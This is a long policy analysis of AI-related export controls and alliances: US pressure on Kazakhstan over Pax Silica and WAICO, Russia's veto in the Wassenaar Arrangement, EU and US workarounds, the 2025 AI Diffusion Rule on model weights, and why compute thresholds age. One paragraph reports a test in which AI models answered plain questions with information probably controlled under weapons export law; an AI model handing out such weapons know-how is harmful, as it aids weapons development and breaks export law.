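On 14 August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, in effect telling them to choose between US-led and competing initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said, and an unnamed American official told Reuters more bluntly that "you can't have it both ways". The draft did not name China. It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose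 expectations conflict with our own".

The draft letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department meant to send it or whether officials might still change it. The department declined to comment. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* also reported that the letter had not been sent. One week after the Reuters story, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. No later public account confirms that it sent the letter. On 22 October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both groups.

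Sending the letter would have changed the terms of Pax Silica after countries had signed. The declaration contains no exclusivity clause, and IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* quotes an earlier State Department release describing the initiative as "not about isolating others". Since the declaration is non-binding, the United States could not accuse Kazakhstan of breaking an obligation. But it could effectively expel Kazakhstan without a formal procedure by no longer inviting it to meetings and leaving it out of projects.

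Kazakhstan has minerals to bargain with. According to The Times of Central Asia, it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, more than any country except Canada. It also produces metals used in electronics and plans to produce gallium, which is used in chips.

But Kazakhstan depends on American technology too. According to RUSI's commentary, both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The country's two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. In June the government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a planned $10 billion site that Madiyev says will hold 100,000 advanced chips. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, Firebird's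 local company and two Kazakh partners signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. So far, Kazakhstan does not seem to have lost its American projects by belonging to both groups.

Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar interviewed, thinks his country is unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China, a neighbour and one of its largest trading partners. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL (2026) understood why Washington was applying pressure but thought it could easily backfire, and doubted that Kazakhstan would prefer Washington to Beijing on every issue. On Line Opinion's *Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) makes the same point about Central Asia as a whole, where a demand for loyalty could give Beijing the advantage.

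### Does exclusivity pay?

Supporters of closed groups usually argue that governments will not share intelligence about smugglers, or their most sensitive technology, with a partner that may pass it on. The American official quoted by Reuters doubted that a country could be a credible "trusted partner" in one technology ecosystem while signing up to a competing Chinese design. The worry is reasonable where members exchange secrets, but it applies less to most of what Pax Silica has done so far, such as a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and a logistics platform for Panama.

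The United States can control chips more precisely through export licences than through coalition membership. It can refuse a licence for a particular data centre or attach conditions to it, as the delay to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer showed. A licensing officer who fears that Chinese engineers will have access to a data centre can restrict chips for that site alone. Excluding Kazakhstan entirely would also put uranium and mineral projects at risk, though these carry little danger of leaking technology.

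The need for shared interests is another reason to be selective, and the record of the export-control regimes supports it. Wassenaar admitted Russia and now cannot update its lists without Russian consent. That danger arose because Wassenaar combined a mixed membership with a veto. Pax Silica's signatories have no veto, so a member with divided loyalties can stay out of a project but cannot stop the others from pursuing it. Such a group can be less strict about admission than Wassenaar, at least until it starts to decide by consensus or share secrets.

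Another argument for exclusion is that it gives the coalition leverage. According to Reuters, the United States hopes that making countries choose sides will deprive China of resources for building advanced AI. But the threat of exclusion works only on a country that values what the coalition offers more than what it would lose by leaving the rival, and Pax Silica still offered little in 2026. Bean found "few tangible outcomes to date" and warned that the initiative would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits. A government has little reason to give up a seat in Shanghai for benefits that have not arrived. The coalition would have more leverage if membership brought chips, capital or access to the best models.

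A strict rule would be hard to reconcile with Washington's own plans. The project in Panama, called Pax Pass, is meant to check and speed up shipments of AI hardware, and Bean reports that its second phase covers several other economies, including some outside Pax Silica. One of them is Indonesia, a founding member of China's organisation, WAICO. The United States evidently expects to need the cooperation of some WAICO members because goods pass through their ports.

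The most common objection to exclusive groups is that they lack legitimacy. At the launch of WAICO, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Defenders can correctly reply that a plurilateral declaration legally binds no outsiders and almost no members, but an excluded country may still find it harder to buy chips or attract investment because of decisions it had no part in. The objection is therefore stronger against coalitions that restrict supply than against those that compare testing methods, which outsiders are free to copy.

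The fear that exclusive groups produce rival blocs is harder to assess. Pax Silica cannot have caused China to propose WAICO, since the proposal came first. It may have helped WAICO recruit, because governments that Washington had not invited had no Pax Silica membership to give up, but there is no direct evidence of this. TNW reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and many of those countries would probably have joined it anyway. At present a country can belong to both groups and carry information and standards between them, so a rule against dual membership would be more divisive than the existence of two groups.

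A coalition could deal with countries like Kazakhstan by attaching conditions to activities instead of membership. Countries that belong to other groups could still sign the declaration, but projects involving sensitive chips or models would require secure buildings, staff checks and a promise not to re-export. The Times of Central Asia comes close to this view when it asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do in WAICO and whether those commitments affect specific Pax Silica projects. This approach would take more administrative work than a loyalty test, and Washington would need to monitor each project, but it would preserve access to Kazakhstan's uranium and minerals.

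### Middle powers and the United Nations

Countries other than the United States and China, often called middle powers, have reasons not to side with either. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that AI power comes from managing dependencies at every level, from critical minerals to legal norms, and that states will not choose sides. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

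At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed that middle powers form their own coalitions, with different ones for different issues. He said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the dominant states and the giant cloud companies. The Paris Call of November 2026 is one attempt at such cooperation. The 2026 cut in foreign access to US models made the idea more attractive.

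Middle powers have few frontier models but control important parts of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, South Korea makes memory chips and Japan makes specialised materials. Together, they might get better terms from Washington than each could alone. But all three have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so they would have to decide whether to bargain with the United States, which leads that coalition. Middle powers would also have to agree on what they wanted, and Canada's interest in affordable access to models differs from the Dutch interest in selling machines.

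On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). A universal framework would give every state a voice and could include both China and the United States, which neither Pax Silica nor WAICO does. It would also include every state that might want to weaken it, and the American delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI nine months before Guterres's call.

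Universal and exclusive bodies can divide the work. In export control, a Security Council resolution sets the general duty and small groups of states write the lists of controlled items. The UN might likewise set a minimum duty for AI, such as reporting serious incidents, and let coalitions decide on chips and access to models. The nuclear, chemical and missile regimes already existed when the Security Council adopted its resolution in 2004, so governments had detailed lists to draw on. AI has no comparable lists yet, and a framework written within a year would probably have to leave most technical detail for later.

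## How are control lists kept current when a member blocks them?

A control list goes out of date because its wording stays fixed while products improve. Regular revisions correct this unless a member blocks them, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most other members have responded by putting the blocked controls into their own law, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

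### Why technical entries age

Wassenaar's entry for powerful computers, numbered 4A003 on the American and European lists, shows how a control ages. A computer needs a licence if its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is above a threshold. According to the EU's version of the list, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), APP measures how fast a machine can add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more. To calculate it, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate R by a weight W and adds up the results:

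APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A cluster of 100 non-vector processors, each with a peak rate of 1.5 teraflops (trillion operations per second), therefore has an APP of 100 × 0.3 × 1.5, or 45 weighted teraflops.

Whether such a cluster needs a licence depends on the year, because members raised the threshold from 3 weighted teraflops after the 2011 plenary to 16 after 2016, 29 after 2017 and 70 after 2022. The example cluster was above the limit in 2018 and is well below it now. National law followed each change some months later. The United States applied the 2011 revisions in July 2012 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012) and the 2016 revisions in August 2017 (Federal Register, 2017). If members had left the threshold at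 3, licensing officers would now be handling applications for fairly ordinary servers.

The metric used in a control can become outdated, as can the threshold. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) ignores those calculations, so a chip that is excellent for AI can have a modest score. Changing the threshold would not correct this. The United States wrote separate rules for AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One parameter in the original rules was the speed at which a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions of its chips for China that stayed below the limit, and the revision dropped that parameter. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) also had to correct errors in the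 revision. The rules needed changes twice within eighteen months, even though no foreign government had a veto over them.

The damage from a veto depends on what the member blocks. If it blocks a higher threshold, the old one stays in force and exporters need licences for increasingly common machines. Blocking a new entry leaves the technology without a common control, and most of Russia's reported vetoes have been of this kind.

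### What Russia's veto has stopped

Wassenaar has continued to update its lists every year since the invasion. In December 2022 its members adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated the entry on high-performance computers, according to the chair's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The chair's statement on 2023 outcomes records new controls on equipment for making certain electronic components, and the one on 2024 outcomes includes a new control on technology for making the metal powders that industrial 3D printers use.

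In 2025, the Wassenaar Arrangement reported changes to entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, among others. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer consider militarily significant. Unlike the three earlier statements, the 2025 statement lists no new controls, but these statements give only examples, so they may leave some out. As of 5 December 2026, members had not published any results from the plenary due that month.

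SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes the recent updates as incremental and reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum (2025) likewise attributes the small number of changes the regimes made in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. Wassenaar's members do not publish rejected proposals, so the best public evidence of what Russia blocked is what other members later adopted without it. Those members' lists concentrate on quantum computers, advanced chips and the machines that make them. Wassenaar can still maintain its controls on older technology, but it struggles to add some of the newest, including items that matter for AI.

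It is less clear why Russia lets any changes through. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Russia values membership for the international status it brings and the power to veto proposals that could harm Russian interests. Routine changes probably do Russia little harm, and vetoing everything would give the other members a stronger reason to leave.

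### How Wassenaar minus one works

Under "Wassenaar minus one," governments adopt controls from texts that members have already negotiated in Wassenaar. Experts may have spent months on a proposal's definitions and thresholds before Russia blocks it. Other governments can still copy the draft after Russia stops the plenary from adopting it. SIPRI notes that a growing number of states have adopted controls on items first proposed and discussed within Wassenaar.

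Each government then puts the text into its own law at its own pace. Norway's government, quoted by CSIS, said effective control depends on as many countries as possible introducing the same controls, because otherwise buyers can get around them.

Governments reward countries that adopt equivalent controls by relaxing licensing for them. Companies can then sell to those allies almost as before and need individual licences mainly for other destinations. Otherwise, a new control would also slow trade between allies.

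Most of the national measures came in 2024. For that year, the table uses CSIS's dates, some of which are when controls were announced and others when they took effect.

| Date | Government | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
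| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, transistor technology, additive manufacturing |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced chips, additive manufacturing |

Additive manufacturing is industrial 3D printing. The governments gave slightly different reasons for acting. Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", while Japan presented its controls as a supplement to Wassenaar. In April 2024 Japan's economy ministry had also proposed stronger catch-all controls and cooperation with countries outside Wassenaar, such as Singapore and Malaysia, so Japan was not relying on a common list alone.

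### The American rule of September 2024

The United States developed the reward furthest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on 6 September 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, from a trade law firm, describes four groups of items:

- quantum computers, with related components, materials, software and technology
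- machines essential for making advanced semiconductor devices
- technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in high-performance chips
- additive manufacturing equipment for metal parts, with related software and technology

The rule introduced worldwide licence requirements for these items. It also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that apply equivalent technical controls to the same items. The exception covers exports to those countries and re-exports by them.

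The bureau checks item by item whether a country's controls are equivalent to American ones, and a table on its website shows which countries qualify for which items. CSIS counted eleven countries and 24 technologies in the original scheme, though not every country qualified for every technology. If a country controls quantum computers but not metal printers, an American company can use the exception to send it the computers but still needs a licence for the printers. The country can extend the exception to the printers by adopting the missing control.

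On 17 September 2024, eleven days after the rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Denmark and Finland to the table and changed Japan's entries to match the controls each country had adopted. The regulation refers to a dated version of the table, so the bureau also had to amend the regulation, which it did on 16 October in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). American law let it make the change without asking for public comment.

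The October rule has no separate procedure for removing a country. The bureau could presumably post a new table that omits the country, either entirely or for a particular item, and amend the date again. The obvious reason to do so would be that the country had repealed an equivalent control. Other governments do not vote on the table, so a country's eligibility depends on the US government's view of that country's law.

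The reward seems modest. The bureau estimated that the October update would reduce the submissions it receives by 50. This figure covers only one update and doesn't measure the value of the goods, but it suggests that few governments would write a new control solely to get the American exception. They probably wanted most of these controls anyway, and the exception removed one objection to adopting them.

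A later American rule used a looser test than the IEC table, which rewards countries for controls they have already adopted. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment, citing its military and commercial partnership with the United States and its commitment to effective export controls. The bureau kept licence requirements for advanced computing items, with some exceptions. If rewards based on partnerships and commitments become common, governments will have less reason to match American controls item by item.

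### The EU's way around the veto

Until 2025 the EU took additions to its common control list from the regimes, so a veto in Wassenaar also kept an item off the EU list. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden filled the gap with national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Goods move freely within the EU's single market, which made those lists easy to evade. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that a company could move goods from a member state that controlled them to one that did not and export them from there.

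In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed a solution and identified Article 17(1) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation as a possible legal basis, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. This article lets the Commission amend the EU's control list by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. But amendments must conform to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export-control regimes or by ratifying treaties.

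Wassenaar had not adopted the new controls, but on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these as the commitments that Article 17(1) requires. It adopted the new list on 8 September, and the list became binding throughout the EU on 15 November.

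The Commission's reading has some support in the text, which refers to what states have accepted and does not expressly require a decision by the regime. But if any joint promise by members counts, the condition limits the Commission very little. Cyprus makes the reading harder to defend, because it is an EU member state but Türkiye has kept it out of Wassenaar, so it could not accept anything as a Wassenaar member. The word "also" may be meant to cover this case. An exporter that loses a sale because of one of the new entries would have the clearest reason to challenge the Commission's reading in court. Governments have little reason to do so, since all 27 accepted the controls.

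The EU gave most of these entries numbers in a "500 series", which distinguishes them from controls that the regimes have adopted. Quantum computers, for example, are under 4A506. Hogan Lovells says this is the first time the EU list has included emerging technologies that the regimes had not agreed to control. The text became binding law less than six months after the member states' notice, but most of the drafting had already happened, and the EU's common controls came 21 months after France's.

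The EU repeated the procedure with an update that it announced in September 2026 and that took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* by AEB, an export-compliance software company. The update added integrated circuits to one existing 500-series entry and extreme-ultraviolet lithography equipment, which is used to print the most advanced chips, to another.

Britain now does this regularly too. A government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) separates changes agreed in the regimes from controls adopted under Britain's "wider international commitments". The second group covers chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The regulations were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, eleven days after the EU's update. In 2024 the French and Japanese measures were seven months apart, so coordination now seems closer,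 at least between Britain and the EU.

### Different texts and no common office

Critics of Wassenaar minus one worry that controls will differ between countries if each country sets them in its own law. Hogan Lovells warned that EU countries' national lists might differ in language, legal form and coverage. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said smaller companies struggled with conflicting national rules, according to CSIS. A component may need a licence in one country and not in another because their thresholds differ slightly.

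The EU's common list has reduced this problem. The Netherlands published changes to its national controls nine days after the EU list took effect and backdated them to that date. Member states still keep national lists, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Under EU law, one member state can require a licence for an item because it is on another's national list.

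Wassenaar does not guarantee identical texts either, and even a single shared law can differ between languages. The European Commission (2026) had to correct some language versions of the Dual-Use Regulation. Diverging texts are therefore a reason to publish the agreed draft, but not a strong reason to wait for Russia.

Without a common secretariat, no office records the reasons for controls adopted outside Wassenaar, as Wassenaar's staff in Vienna do for the official lists. Wassenaar's denial notices cover items on its own list, so they do not automatically cover a refusal to license an item controlled only under national or EU law. EU law requires member states to notify one another of refusals, but this requirement does not extend to Japan, Canada or the United States. Those governments can exchange information separately, but a licensing officer then has to know whom to ask.

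Countries that copy Wassenaar's list also miss the extra controls, such as the EU's 500-series entries. Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, said in August 2026 that it holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries and called its lists a public good. A partner that relies on those lists can copy the EU list instead, but may have political reasons not to, especially if it sees the extra controls as part of a dispute between the West and China.

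### Legitimacy and American influence

The phrase "minus one" suggests that only Russia disagrees, which is probably too simple. At least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 participants had adopted controls of this kind by November 2025, counting all its EU members plus the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway. The other ten include Russia, India, South Korea, South Africa and Türkiye. Some may have adopted similar controls too, and others may have been content to let Russia take the blame for a veto that suited them. Outsiders cannot tell, because the negotiations are confidential.

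A list that India and South Africa have accepted is harder to dismiss as a Western instrument. European governments also fear that a new regime would appear to target China openly and damage trade, according to CSIS. Supporters can reply that most members should not have to leave a new technology uncontrolled because one of them is at war and benefits from the delay. This argument is persuasive for the members' own exports, but less so to a country that had no part in writing the controls and must follow them to get a licence exception.

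Dependence on the United States is a more serious weakness. Washington offers the best-developed reward, and CSIS expects it may return to unilateral measures that apply abroad if its partners do not adopt equivalent controls. American priorities can also change. SIPRI found that Western countries' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because US policy changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* describes work throughout the year to align other countries' controls with American ones, which shows continued interest in agreement, but on American terms.

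The allies can write their own rules without waiting for an American one. France, Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain all acted before the American rule, and the EU adopted its common list after a new administration had taken office in Washington. The allies may still need American pressure in difficult cases. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's chipmaking machines to China under such pressure. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) presents the common EU list partly as a way to keep individual member states from facing such pressure alone.

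The EU's own reward is its general export authorisations, which let companies send many listed items to a few close partners without individual licences. But these authorisations do not depend on whether the partner has adopted a matching control for each item, so they give it little reason to update its list. An EU version of the IEC table would make the method less dependent on the United States.

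### Could another voting rule do better?

CSIS reports that experts favour licence exceptions for now and, in the longer term, smaller groups of countries with important technology industries. Such a group would still need a way to update its control list when members disagree.

Sunset dates, like those in Wassenaar's validity notes, work well for removing controls that have outlived their purpose. But if renewing an entry requires consensus, a hostile member can end the control by withholding consent. This has not always happened. In December 2022, Wassenaar's members confirmed earlier controls on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools, even though Russia could have objected. A group that expects serious disputes would do better to set a fixed date for reviewing each entry and keep the entry in force until members agree to change it.

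Delegated updates let a smaller body change technical details within limits that governments have set. In the EU, the Commission drafts the new list, and the Council and the European Parliament have two months to object. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven uses of this power between September 2021 and December 2025. Six changed the control list, and the other removed Russia as a destination for general export authorisations. The governments and Parliament limited the power to five years, which can be extended. The Commission's report was due nine months before the five years ended but is dated less than two months before then.

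An informal group has no equivalent of the Commission, but its members could agree on a formula once and let experts apply it. The threshold for computers, for example, could rise each year with the performance of processors on general sale. No member could then block a routine increase. But a formula would not have added quantum computers, which needed a new entry, and it would not make APP a good measure of AI chips. Governments would also argue over the formula, because it would affect whose products need a licence. Delegation works much better for regularly adjusting an entry than for creating one, which limits its use for anything as new as a control on model weights.

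Qualified majorities could help a group add new entries over a member's objection, for example by requiring support from only three-quarters of members. The EU is only a partial precedent, because all 27 member states had accepted the new controls before the Commission acted in 2025.

In an informal group, each member applies the list through its own law, so a majority vote would settle only what the official list contains and could not bind the minority. Voting would still improve on Wassenaar minus one, because the secretariat could maintain the new entries, non-members could copy a single list, and denial notices could cover every item on it. Members that voted against an entry could record a reservation, much as Russia and Ukraine did for the whole dual-use list in 1996.

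Some governments would refuse to join a coalition that adds entries to its control list by majority vote, even if members could record reservations. An official entry puts political pressure on a member that opposed it, and that member's companies may lose business with countries that apply it. Majority voting, like a rule on expulsion, is easiest to adopt when a coalition is founded. But the founders would have to accept that buyers can look up which members have recorded reservations and order from suppliers there.

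## Can an AI model be put on a control list?

The United States has put AI model weights on its control list once, in January 2025. The entry covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but the government never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Whether such an entry can work depends first on what it covers, which could be the weights, hosted access, the model's outputs or the know-how for training it.

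### Weights, access, outputs and know-how

Weights fit existing export law best because they are a file. A developer exports them by sending the file abroad, even to its own server in another country. Customs officers do not see this happen, so a government depends on the developer's records, the data-centre operator or its own intelligence services to learn of an export. Training is easier to notice because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. The bureau therefore advised American cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers training very large models whether they meant to export the weights. A licence for weights would name the recipient, say where the weights would be stored and set security conditions.

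Hosted access is harder to call an export, since the customer receives only the model's answers. A government that wanted to license it would have to define a controlled service, perhaps by volume of use or by where the customer has its headquarters. The developer and its cloud host can see who connects, but customers can disguise their location or buy through a reseller. A licence would in effect set rules for an account, including which logs the developer must keep. A government can also issue a directive to a single company, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026. Renting out chips so that a foreign company can train its own model is a different service, and the United States wrote a separate rule for it in November 2026.

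An AI model's outputs may already fall under export law. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that American rules define controlled technology by its content, so a schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The article also reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and making no attempt to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weaponry. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests provide little evidence of how useful the information was.

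Just Security argues that the company running the model is the most plausible exporter and could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. But the company can hardly apply for a licence before the model has produced the answer. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can fake. Information already in the public domain is exempt, but a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and only the developer is in a position to notice. A duty to block a few of the most dangerous subjects seems workable, unlike licensing individual answers.

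Training know-how includes unpublished methods, code and the experience of engineers. A company exports it by emailing documents or explaining a method on a call with colleagues abroad. This is the hardest of the four to detect, because people take what they know with them when they change jobs. An export licence that allows a named recipient to receive specified technology could cover such transfers, but somebody must first write down which methods are secret enough to control. The new entry in the 2025 rule covered only weights, although the bureau acknowledged that proprietary methods let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power. Data centres operating under the rule did have to guard those methods as carefully as the weights, though.

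### Exports that never leave the country

Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A company in California that shows controlled designs to a visiting South African engineer may need a licence, just as it might if it emailed the designs to South Africa.

This rule is awkward for AI companies because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of their technical staff, and models in internal use may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. The 2025 rule therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and 18 partner countries, whatever the employee's nationality. The exemption also covered long-term contractors who worked full-time and only for the company, but not short-term contractors or visiting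 academics. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits and logs of who used what. Universities and defence companies already use such plans.

EU law has no general rule of this kind and mainly controls technology that leaves the EU. Even if every coalition member adopted the same control-list entry for model weights, the same meeting between an engineer and a foreign visitor could require a licence in San Francisco but not in Paris.

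### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first ever. Control-list entry 4E091 covered a model's weights if the developer had not published them and had used at least 10²⁶ operations, or calculations, to train the model. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. If other closed models had generated the data for more than a tenth of the training, the developer also had to add the operations used to train the largest of them.

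The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two main reasons for controlling weights. Someone who steals the weights can remove a model's safeguards more easily, and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do. The bureau chose training compute, measured in operations, as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

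Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models were exempt too if they were trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the best open-weight model, since people would have little reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Models derived from open-weight models were exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gave the 2.5 × 10²⁵ limit as 2 × 10²⁵.

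*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such an exemption defeats the purpose of the control, which it compares to guarding a factory whose blueprints are online. That criticism was too harsh for January 2025, when the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold and judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. But the entry could protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, so it would lose its value if that lead disappeared.

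The rule also sorted countries into what commentators called three tiers. The table simplifies the terms for each.

| Destination | Advanced chips | Listed weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | No licence for companies based there, if they certified compliance | Licence exception, with security conditions |
| Most other countries | Small orders free; larger ones up to a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips | Presumption of denial for local companies; companies from partner countries could store weights in secure facilities |
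| Arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. According to the White House, governments in the middle tier could double their chip cap by aligning their export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States. Data-centre operators could also apply for a vetted status with much larger allowances.

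The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. Sixteen other EU members were in the middle tier, and Cyprus was in the most restricted one because American export rules list it among arms-embargoed countries. The tiers therefore divided the EU's single market. Israel and Singapore, which later helped to found Pax Silica, were also in the middle tier. The United States drew up this list alone, and it also claimed authority over weights produced abroad with chips subject to American export law. A company in Paris that trained a large closed model on such chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer.

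The security conditions appear in the regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. They were detailed:

- Storage devices for weights could not hold any other organisation's data.
- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the interface had to be a narrow, closely reviewed one.
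- People with a work history in the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country could not have unescorted access.
- Server areas could have no windows, and sites needed either a roving guard or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

For one terabyte of weights, the six-month limit works out to about 63 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out text faster than that, so its developer could not have relied on slow output alone to protect the model.

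The rule did not restrict hosted access. The bureau wanted to control where weights and large groups of chips were located so that people everywhere could keep using the models through apps and programming interfaces. This is probably the rule's most useful idea for a coalition, since members could protect the weights without first agreeing on which foreign customers to turn away.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

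On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Officials had instructions not to enforce it, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the regulations themselves had not changed. They still included a licence requirement for model weights.

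That position lasted 18 months. The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule deletes entry 4E091. Some provisions on chips survive, including those that apply American rules worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

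As of December 2026, the American control list has no entry for model weights, so a developer sending them to an ordinary company in most countries no longer has to consider one. General restrictions on sanctioned countries, blacklisted buyers and weapons programmes still apply to closed weights, as they do to other unlisted technology, but these depend on the recipient or the intended use.

A future US control-list entry could also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The free-speech problem is most serious for a ban on publishing weights, which the 2025 rule avoided by exempting published weights.

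### Why a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every H months, the time until a fraction 1/k is enough is:

t = H × log₂ k

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 halvings). A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 could be matched with 10²⁵ by the spring of 2027. If the licensing threshold stayed fixed at 10²⁶, the developer of the later model could export its weights without a licence.

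More recent estimates of the rate are higher. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every six months. At that rate, a tenth of the compute is enough after about 20 months, so a threshold set in January 2025 would be ten times too high by September 2026. If the compute needed halved every three months, the same drop would take only ten months, less than one round of negotiation in Wassenaar.

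These figures are rough. Epoch AI's range ran from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold reduction in training compute could take anywhere from 17 to 47 months. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools or more time to reason, which make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute.

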